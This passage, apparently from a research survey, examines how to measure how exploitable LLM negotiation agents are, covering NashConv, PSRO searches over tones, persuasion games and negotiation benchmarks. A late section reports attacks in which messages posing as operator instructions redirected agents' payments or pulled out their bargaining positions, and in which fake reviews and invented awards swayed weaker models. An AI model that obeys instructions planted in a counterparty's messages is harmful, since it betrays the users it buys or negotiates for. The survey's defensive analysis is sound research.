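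Gemp and colleagues measured these errors on scripted dialogues with known payoffs. They used the larger of their two models for the later experiments. Its payoff estimates were off by an average of 6% of the possible range in fruit trading and 7% in scheduling, and had the wrong sign 2% of the time in fruit trading and 12% in scheduling. The scripts consist of a plain offer and a plain answer, so errors may be more common in real haggling. Debate has no correct payoff to compare with, because the model's verdict is the payoff.

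*LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) also uses a model to set the payoffs. One model scores every ending of a generated game tree, and the system then finds an equilibrium by working backwards from the endings. The solution is exact for those scores, but the scores are only the model's estimates of what each ending is worth.

### What the NashConv figures certify

Gemp and colleagues generated 200 games in each domain and used CFR to find a strategy for choosing instructions. They then calculated two figures. The first is the NashConv when both players follow the solver's strategy. The second, which they call CFR gain, is how much a player gains by switching to the solver's strategy when both players had been using the uninformative instruction "any". The last two columns of the table come from a separate test of whether a classifier could tell from a message which instruction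 the larger model had received:

| Domain | NashConv | Gain from the solver's guidance | Instruction recognized | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.024 | 0.106 | 47% | 33% |
| Meeting scheduling | 0.010 | 0.037 | 26% | 14% |
| Fruit trading | 0.009 | 0.038 | 43% | 33% |

The NashConv of 0.009 in fruit trading applies to the messages the language model wrote for each tone in the tree and the payoffs the scoring model assigned. If both traders follow the solver's strategy, the amounts each could gain by choosing differently among the listed tones add up to 0.009 on average. These alternatives include strategies that choose a different tone after each message.

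Besides unlisted tones and better wording, the figure leaves out messages that mislead the scoring model. It also leaves out the choice of what to offer. A trader who always demands four kiwis for a banana might do very well, but the figure doesn't cover that strategy because the solver chooses only the tone and the language model chooses the offer.

NashConv can also be low because the instructions have little effect. If the model ignored them completely, every tone would produce the same kinds of message, and no player could gain by switching. The 75 of 100 debate messages mentioned earlier came from the smaller model, and the table shows that the classifier did much worse on messages from the larger one. The larger model was especially poor at sounding submissive, and the classifier recognized that tone 17% of the time. When told to propose Saturday, the larger model once wrote that it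 needed to meet on Friday and wasn't available on Saturday. The classifier may have caused some of the failures, but the low rates make it harder to interpret a small NashConv as evidence of good play.

The gains of 0.037 to 0.106 suggest that the choice of instruction mattered, but part of them may be luck, because the researchers seem to have measured them in the same trees that the solver had searched. For example, suppose the style of argument makes no difference and every debate is a coin toss. A tree with one sampled debate for each of three styles and "any" would then contain at least one win with probability 15/16. A solver that picks the winning branch would appear to win 94% of the time, while the unguided model wins 50%. Taking more samples per instruction reduces this effect.

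Gemp and colleagues avoided the problem in a test on new games. They trained a small neural network to predict the solver's choices from a numerical representation of the conversation, then used it to guide the model in games it hadn't seen. When two players could choose between the guided and unguided models, in equilibrium they chose the guided one about 76% of the time in fruit trading but only 44% of the time in scheduling. The researchers suspect that the representation contained too little information about which day to propose.

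### Zero NashConv over a list of prompts

Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, develops a general theory of games in which players choose the instructions (prompts) given to a language model, which then chooses the moves. If the list of prompts is finite, at least one equilibrium exists, though players may have to choose their prompts at random. As with intents, a player limited to the list can do no better against a fixed opponent than one who can choose freely.

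A rock-paper-scissors example from the same work shows how large the difference can be. Each player has two prompts. One of the first player's prompts produces rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and one of the second player's produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each player's other prompt produces all three moves equally often. Every pair of prompts then gives both players an average payoff of 0. (The paper gives small positive payoffs for some pairs, which don't follow from its probabilities.) Neither player can gain by switching prompts, so NashConv over the list is zero.

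Suppose both players use their uneven prompts. If the first player could choose moves directly, it could earn 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 by always playing scissors. The second player could earn 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if it could also choose moves directly. NashConv is therefore 0.5 in the ordinary game, although it is zero over the list of prompts.

### How PSRO found "angry"

PSRO lets the list grow. Gemp and colleagues' version starts with a few instructions, plays them against each other and records the average payoffs in a table. A solver finds an equilibrium of the table. A language model then suggests new instructions, and the program scores each one against that equilibrium and adds the best one to the list. This repeats until the search finds nothing new or the researchers stop it.

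A made-up zero-sum example shows what a new instruction can do to NashConv. Each entry is the payoff to the player who uses the tone on the left:

| | Against calm | Against submissive | Against angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Submissive | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Angry | −1 | 2 | 0 |

If the list contains only "calm" and "submissive", both players choose "submissive", and NashConv is zero. Once "angry" is added, each could gain 2 by switching to it, so the same pair of strategies has a NashConv of 4. The solver then finds a new equilibrium in which each player is calm half the time and uses each of the other two tones a quarter of the time. NashConv over the longer list is zero again, so a low value doesn't indicate that the list is complete.

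The actual fruit-trading run began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any". In the first equilibrium, "submissive" had the highest probability. The search then added "angry" as an approximate best response to that equilibrium, and "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" in later rounds. The published algorithm keeps the existing instructions as candidates, so it returns a new one only if it scores higher than all of them. By the program's estimate, "angry" was therefore a profitable deviation that the first list did not include.

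This is direct evidence that NashConv can be low over a hand-picked list that omits an effective way of speaking, though the published results include only the changes in the tones' probabilities, not how much "angry" gained. The estimate could also be too high, because the best of several noisy scores is often high partly by chance. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that no finite search can cover all of language.

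With the added tones, "submissive" lost its lead, and by the end of the run the most likely tones in the equilibrium were "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic". When the researchers chose the Nash bargaining solution instead, the run ended on "calm". They suggest that both traders may get more in total by staying calm, even though each has a reason to be more forceful. In a run on meeting scheduling with the same four starting tones, "submissive" again led at first, but a mixture of "assertive" and "happy" later replaced it.

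These experiments also show that intents can include tone. If the list consists of tones, the solver can compare a friendly message with an angry one. Other designers leave tone outside the solved game. In *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026), the negotiation agent uses classical game theory to set prices, while a separate learning rule picks one of five moral framings for the message.

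### Choosing among sampled sentences

*Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (Aryan, 2025) defines games in which the utterances are the actions. In a simulated trial, a prosecutor and a defendant take turns speaking, and a judge reads the conversation and either gives a verdict or lets it continue. The game is zero-sum between the prosecutor and the defendant, and the number and length of messages are limited, so an exact solution exists in principle, but computing it is impractical.

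Aryan therefore tested a very small search with GPT-4o playing all the roles. An ordinary prosecutor asked whatever question the model produced, while a strategic one simulated ten possibilities and asked the question most likely to convince the judge. The ordinary prosecutor won 27% of 100 trials, and the strategic one won 64%.

If we treat "question the defendant" as a single intent, this resembles comparing the decoder's average wording with the best of ten samples. The 37-percentage-point difference suggests a large within-label gap, even without a search for unusual messages. But Aryan used only one criminal case, and the instructions to the two prosecutors may have differed in other ways. The questions also differed in content, so a longer list of intents might have captured part of the gain.

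### Persuasion with a published rule

Researchers have also applied PSRO to Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to say, and the receiver knows the rule. A standard example is a professor who writes recommendation letters to an employer. One third of the students are strong and the rest are weak. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one and gets 0 if it doesn't hire. The professor gains 1 whenever a student is hired.

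The professor's best rule is to recommend every strong student and a fraction x of the weak ones. The employer will follow the recommendation as long as

$$\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{3}x \ge 0$$

so x can be at most 1/2. The professor then recommends 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of all students, and the employer hires them. An honest professor would place only 1/3. Two messages, "recommend" and "do not recommend", are enough in this model.

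*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the letters from detailed descriptions of the students. The players choose among prompts that specify features such as the tone or the amount of detail, and PSRO searches for new features and new settings for existing ones. To represent the professor's commitment, the program shows the employer the main parts of the professor's prompt along with the letter, whereas the fruit traders see only the message.

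Li and colleagues report that exploitability fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds. For comparison, the professor's best expected payoff in the letter game is 2/3. But the 0.1 measures abstract exploitability, because it comes from a simplified version in which a model rates each letter from 0 to 1 for how strongly it supports the student, and the program rounds the rating to 0 or 1. Together, these steps act as an encoder with two labels, so two equally positive letters have the same effect however they are worded.

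When the employer could respond to the full letter, the researchers instead compared how often the sender lied or told the truth with the rates in the simplified version. The rates were similar, but overall performance was slightly worse. For conversations over several rounds, they reported average performance because they had no known equilibrium to compare with. Neither measure shows how much a sender could gain by writing a letter that no listed prompt would produce.

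The researchers also kept only the ten most likely prompts to save computing time. Keeping fewer made the results much worse, while keeping more than about 10 to 15 made little difference. This suggests a short list can represent most of what their search finds, but the comparison doesn't cover prompts the search never proposes.

The solution also depends on which model writes the messages. When an ordinary safety-trained model wrote them, the sender learned to describe strong students, guilty defendants and patrolled roads truthfully every time, but it didn't always do so with a version of LLaMA that lacked such training.

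### Models, programs and social groups as moves

The entries on a list can also be language models. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), two players each choose one of 13 models to bargain, negotiate or persuade for them, and the payoffs come from recorded games between those models. The payoff table is small enough for a solver to list its equilibria exactly. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another of the 13 models, but a player might still gain by giving the same model a better prompt.

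In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each new strategy as a computer program. The best version had an exploitability of 25.2 ± 20.3 in repeated rock-paper-scissors, measured within a population of opponents. The paper also notes that in this kind of search, the equilibrium often puts most of its probability on the latest strategy, so the next one may beat that strategy but do badly against others. The same could happen with tones if "angry" is chosen mainly because it works on "submissive" traders.

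Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, argue that equilibria over small sets of tones or styles may give little guidance about behaviour outside those sets. In their alternative, each agent chooses how closely to imitate different groups of people. If ν_d(y | x) is the probability that a model of group d gives answer y to question x, an agent with weights w_d answers with probability

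$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, \nu_d(y \mid x)$$

The weights can vary continuously, and under the paper's assumptions about payoffs, a formula gives the equilibrium without a search. The paper applies it to agents that compete for attention on social media, where in some equilibria every agent ignores the opinions of certain groups.

This is a much richer set of behaviours than four tones, but the formula has the same structure as one for an opponent who chooses intents at random and uses a fixed decoder to write the messages, with the group models as the decoders. An agent can't favour one especially effective answer unless some group's model already does. The payoffs also depend only on the weights, not on the individual messages, so an agent at equilibrium might still gain from better wording.

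### A list that limits only the agent

A restricted list can support a guarantee if it limits the agent but not its opponent. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) studies a version of Twenty Questions in which an opponent secretly chooses the hardest item and must then answer truthfully. At each step, a language model proposes a few questions and a solver sets the probability of asking each one. The aim is to identify the item with as few questions as possible, whichever item the opponent chooses.

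In the example, the possible items are Oppenheimer, Alan Turing and *A Beautiful Mind*, and the answer to each of the three questions is "no" for exactly one item. If the player picks the first question at random, it has a 1/3 chance of identifying the item immediately. Otherwise a second question is enough, so the average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 questions. If the first question can't be "Is it a person?", which singles out the film, the opponent can always choose the film, and the player will always need two questions.

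Cui and colleagues point out that the shorter list understates how well the questioner could do with every question available. The worst-case result is still a guarantee, because the solver has considered every item the opponent can choose and the questioner can follow the strategy. This matches the poker experiments, in which a player with only one bet size was almost safe when the solver had considered all of the opponent's bets. The guarantee holds only if the answers are correct, and in the questioning experiments another language model supplied them.

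Even this game takes a lot of computation to solve. Building the full tree for 25 items took five to six hours and produced 3,763 information sets. For larger sets, Cui and colleagues look only a few questions ahead from the current position and estimate the value of what follows, much as poker programs do. Because the complete strategy depends on those estimates, they measured its worst performance across the possible items. It did better than direct prompting and an earlier search method in every setting they tested. They could measure this because the opponent only chooses an item from a known set.

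## Experiments and competitions in which wording or tone changed the outcome

A solver can compare only the instructions or messages on its list. To measure how much wording matters against a particular agent, a researcher has to change the sentences around the offers, keep the offers the same and see whether the payoffs change. Ideally, the agent would read many paraphrases of one offer at the same point in the same negotiation. None of the studies below does exactly this, but some come much closer than others. In the most controlled study, a program sets one side's prices and only the accompanying messages vary. Other studies change the appeal or personality in one side's instructions, which can also change its offers. In an open competition, every entrant writes a different prompt, so almost anything can vary.

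In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car with ten contract terms. The final agreements depended much more on the first price an agent proposed than on how much the two agents valued each term. So if an agent with a friendly persona opens with a modest demand and then earns less, the modest demand may be the cause rather than the friendliness.

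### Fixed prices, different messages

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a simulated buyer or seller whose prices come from a program. At each turn, the program decides whether to accept, make a counter-offer or walk away, based on its private price limit, its urgency, its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) and the recent offers. After deciding, it picks a mood and a posture, such as holding firm or applying pressure, and GPT-5.2 writes a message to match, which can't alter the price.

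Four of the simulator's counterpart types form two pairs. Both types in a pair follow the same price rules, but one sends messages that reveal its stance and the other sends noncommittal ones. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models against these four types, each in 800 negotiations where a deal was possible. They scored each model by its share of the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept. In the television example, the surplus is $50, so a share of 0.6 is worth $30.

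All 13 models earned less when the messages revealed the stance. Such messages shouldn't hurt a perfectly rational negotiator on average, because it could always ignore them. The models' losses ranged from 0.009 to 0.072 of the surplus, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for nine models. The median loss, 0.044, would be about $2.20 on the television.

The messages may not be responsible for all of this. The benchmark also includes three simple programs that concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer and never read a message. The published scores allow the same comparison for them:

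| Negotiator | Change in share of surplus when messages reveal the stance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (largest loss) | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 |
| Median of the 13 models | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 (smallest loss) | −0.01 |
| Program that concedes 10% | −0.04 |
| Program that concedes 1% | −0.03 |
| Program that concedes 30% | 0.00 |

Two of the three programs lost almost as much as the median model, although messages could not have influenced them. The most likely cause is chance differences between the negotiations the simulator generated for each type of counterpart. All the models played the same negotiations, so an unfavourable set would lower all their scores together. The agreement among the 13 models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

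Another experiment in the same study tested the effect of the words more directly by switching off the counterpart's messages for Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-4o-mini while keeping the price rules. Against five of the six counterpart types, all three models did at least as well without messages. GPT-4o-mini's average share rose from 0.188 to 0.216. But the researchers didn't match the negotiations in the two runs one to one, so some of these differences may again be due to chance.

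The loss also shrank for all 11 participating models when they negotiated over real Amazon products with a public reference price. The median reduction was 0.040, nearly as large as the original median loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reference price kept agents from overreacting to messages. A simpler explanation that also fits the result is that chance had inflated the original loss.

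The simulator did not include messages such as "my mother is sick." GPT-5.2 wrote its messages to express a mood, and nobody searched for the wording that would extract the most money. The experiments therefore suggest that ordinary differences in tone cost these agents at most a few percent of the surplus, whereas the within-label gap depends on the most effective wording.

Some agents are easy to exploit without special wording. *LLM Rationalis?* had small GPT models bargain over a house by exchanging only prices. Any price between $225,000 and $235,000 suited both sides.

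*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini consistently settled at $225,000, the seller's limit, while people settled around $230,000. The sellers revealed their limit early, so a buyer only had to wait.

### An appeal that changed the text but not the result

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between a holder, who has $100 and instructions to keep as much of it as possible, and a requester, who tries to raise money for a cause and can use only messages to persuade the holder. Fifteen agents played each other in both roles, for 1,049 games. The researchers told the requester to speak for one identifiable person in half of the games and for a group of people in a crisis in the other half.

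The instructions clearly changed what requesters wrote. Requesters named a particular person in 80% of their messages under the first instruction and 44% under the second. Holders gave away 19.8% of the money when the appeal was for one person and 22.0% when it was for a group. A statistical test ruled out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The small observed difference may be partly an accident, because technical failures ended 35 of the one-person games on the first turn with no transfer. Excluding those games would raise the 19.8% to about 21.2%.

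The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, while the identity of the agent requesting it explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. As holders, Grok 4.1 Fast gave away nothing, Grok 4 gave away 0.3%, DeepSeek-V3.2 1.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 30%. Holders that often refused the opening request tended to lose the least.

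Training can change this resistance in either direction. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to imitate two of the holders that never lost, and the share it gave away fell from 94.8% to 1.0%. They also trained a better requester, which took 99.0% from the untrained holder but only 2.1% from the trained one. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, with almost no refusals among them, raised its losses as a holder from 12.4% to 83.5%. An exploitability figure for the original model would therefore be a poor estimate for the fine-tuned one.

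A holder that refuses every request has no within-label gap in this game, because no wording gets it to pay. For the other holders, the null result doesn't rule out a large gap, because the experiment compared two broad kinds of appeal, each averaged over thousands of messages. Comparing those averages would miss a holder's weakness to an especially effective plea if both instructions produced that plea equally rarely, as the decoder did in the earlier example of the pleading buyer. Sadab and colleagues warn that optimized or more varied requesters might do better. Requesters also chose how much money to ask for, so the experiment didn't hold the request fixed.

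### The same payoffs under another description

Researchers can also change the story around a game while keeping its payoffs the same. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games with two moves, A and B. They measured how accurately the models' internal states represented hidden facts such as the opponent's strategy. Their main findings held when they presented the games as financial decisions, renamed the moves or changed the order of the prompt.

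Stable beliefs don't guarantee stable play, and this check didn't measure payoffs. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models consistently favoured certain action letters, which partly explained their poor choices. Renaming two moves leaves the payoffs and the game-theoretic analysis unchanged, but it could change what such a model does. An opponent who knew about the bias could profit from it.

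### Separating the offer from the text

Several newer systems record formal offers separately from messages, as Bergemann and colleagues do. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a market in which every message comes with a structured contract and a deal requires both sides to propose identical contracts. Researchers can use these records to check whether two agents made the same offers, but the records alone don't show what the messages contributed.

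*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a buyer that writes a public message each turn and, in a separate field, a formal move such as an offer of $35. At first, the buyer opened close to its full budget. Within about 12 steps of training it learned to open very low, and many negotiations then ended in deadlock. Its results later recovered, which the researchers attribute to better persuasion, and it remained effective against sellers with hostile personas. But the offers and the messages both changed during training, so the recovery doesn't show how much persuasion added. Replaying the trained buyer's offers with plain messages would help measure persuasion's contribution.

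Pricing alone can explain much of a model's success in negotiation. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, Bergemann and colleagues found that the best model opened aggressively and then conceded in measured steps. It had the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals.

In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the choice of a strategy from the response that carries it out. They gave some agents a description of how the opponent had been behaving and compared them with agents that didn't have it. In persuasion games, when agents used the description only to choose a strategy, its estimated effect was negative. When it could also change the message or the decision to buy, agents scored an estimated 5.9 percentile points higher than those without it. This fits the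 idea that a better intent may help little if the agent's response stays the same. However, the confidence interval for the 5.9 points includes zero, and any gain may not come from wording alone, since the description could also change purchases.

### Warmth and dominance in an open competition

Cosentino and colleagues recount that an earlier test platform, NegotiationArena (2024), showed that tactics such as aggression can change payoffs. The largest body of evidence on tone comes from an MIT-led competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The 253 entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer or the price of a chair. In the lease and job negotiations, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

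The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals. In the fitted model for the chair negotiation, raising warmth from 25 to 75 increases the chance of a deal from about 60% to 69%. In the lease and job negotiations, the same increase was associated with about 130 more points on average when failed negotiations were included, but about 30 fewer points among completed deals, which were typically worth about 1,800. Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often. Dominant agents earned slightly more from completed lease and job deals, but in completed chair deals neither trait clearly affected the value an agent claimed.

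These effects are small, with warmth and dominance together explaining less than 1% of the variation in each of the regressions for points, value and partner ratings. A tone that shifts the average this little could still work very well against a particular agent, but the published averages wouldn't show it.

The results also do not separate tone from offers, because agents given different prompts differ in much more than tone. The "Mr. Nice Guy" prompt, which scored 95 for warmth, tells the agent to thank its partner constantly, but also to propose an elaborate side deal and then offer $0 for the table on sale. "The Art of the Deal", which scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance, tells the agent to begin with extreme demands. The "Loser" prompt, at the cold and submissive extreme, only asks for the worst negotiator possible. A fairer test would take the offers from one set of negotiations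 and have warm and cold agents write only the sentences around them.

The agent with the best combined results had instructions to prepare carefully before negotiating, and it worked out its goals, acceptable prices and likely concessions. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for partner satisfaction. This preparation may have contributed more to its success than the way it spoke.

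### Claims, relationships and instructions outside the list

Some messages, if they have any effect, work by introducing things that aren't in the game. A paraphrase test should treat these messages separately from rewordings of the same offer because they add new content.

False claims about the outside world can change the outcome. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents choose restaurants or contractors for their customers. The researchers added invented awards, fake reviews or warnings about competitors to a business's description and counted how many of three possible payments it received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted well, but gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B paid businesses with false credentials or invented popularity more often. An encoder might give all these descriptions the same label,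 such as "advertise the restaurant", although their effects on the weaker models were very different.

An agent that resists false claims can still be exploited in other ways. In the same market, every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, doing so between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. A business could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from inventing an award, and a list of intents or a search over wordings would not reveal this unless it also recorded timing.

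There is less evidence on appeals to a relationship. Warm agents in the MIT-led competition thanked their partners more and used "we" more often, and their partners rated the negotiations more highly. But the competition consisted of single encounters, so the agents had no past or future relationship to protect. The "Mr. Nice Guy" agent also promised favours it had no way to deliver, such as building a website for free. The study gives its prompt as an example but doesn't isolate the effect of such promises. Testing that effect properly would require repeated games in which an agent could remember whether its partner had kept its word.

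Some messages try to replace the reading agent's instructions by posing as text from its operator, rather than making an offer or an argument. In *Magentic Marketplace*, such text often led GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the business that used it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was partly vulnerable to the stronger version in the restaurant market, and Sonnet 4.5 again resisted almost completely. In the MIT-led competition, the agent that claimed the most value used text of this kind to make its partners reveal their bargaining positions. Its partners' ratings put it in the bottom 4% for satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking.

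Including text that gives the agent instructions in a search for better wordings could hide the effects of other wordings. If such text wins every game, the researcher learns that the agent obeys instructions from strangers, but not whether it also gives in to pleading. The remedies also differ, since a developer might stop the agent from treating incoming text as instructions and still leave it open to a sad story. It makes sense to report the gain from each kind of content separately.

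### Measuring two figures for one agent

A researcher could measure how much an agent loses to wording as follows:

1. Choose a list of intents and a decoder, and find the sequence of intents that earns the opponent most. Its gain over the baseline is the abstract exploitability.
2. Keep that sequence and all the formal offers. Generate many wordings of each intent, and discard any that change the offer or that the encoder labels differently.
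3. Play half of the games with randomly chosen wordings, and pick the wording with the highest average payoff.
4. Play the other half with only that wording and the decoder's usual ones, and report the difference beside the abstract exploitability.

If ū₁ and ū₂ are the opponent's average payoffs in the first and second halves, the reported gain is

$$\hat g = \bar u_2(m^*) - \bar u_2(D), \qquad m^* = \arg\max_m \bar u_1(m)$$

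where m* is the chosen wording and D stands for the decoder's usual wordings. For a conversation with several turns, m* is a set of wordings, one for each intent. Three intents with 50 wordings each already give 125,000 combinations, so in practice the researcher would have to improve one turn at a time or keep one style throughout.

The games need splitting because the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a seller concedes to 20% of requests regardless of wording. A researcher who tries 50 wordings 20 times each can expect the best one to succeed about 42% of the time. With payoffs of 6 for a concession and 2 for a refusal, this looks like a gain of 0.87 per request. In new games, the same wording succeeds about 20% of the time, and the apparent gain disappears.

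The two halves should also contain different items and price limits, so that the chosen wording can't depend on the details of one product. Within the second half, both versions should face the same negotiations, to avoid the chance differences that complicate the results of Zhang and colleagues. Sadab and colleagues have already split games for another purpose, comparing how often holders refused the opening request in one half with their losses in the other. The correlation was −0.75, nearly the same as in the full data.

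A test that rewords only one sequence of intents can miss the weakness. For the pleading buyer, the best abstract choice was to accept the seller's offer, which leaves no request to reword, so the measured gain would be zero. Researchers should therefore also reword sequences that look slightly unprofitable and compare the results with the best abstract payoff. The difference estimates a lower bound on the within-label gap.

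The estimate remains a lower bound however many wordings the researcher tries, because a better message might contain an argument that no generator produced, or depend on something the agent said earlier. The second-half average also has sampling error, so a cautious researcher would report the lower end of its confidence interval. With payoffs between 2 and 6 and 200 independent games for each version, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.2.

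Zhang and colleagues' simulator already has many of the necessary parts. It sets the price before a language model writes the message, so a researcher could keep the price rules and search for the sentences that cost the tested agent the most. None of the studies in this section reports both abstract exploitability and a gain from rewording for the same agent.
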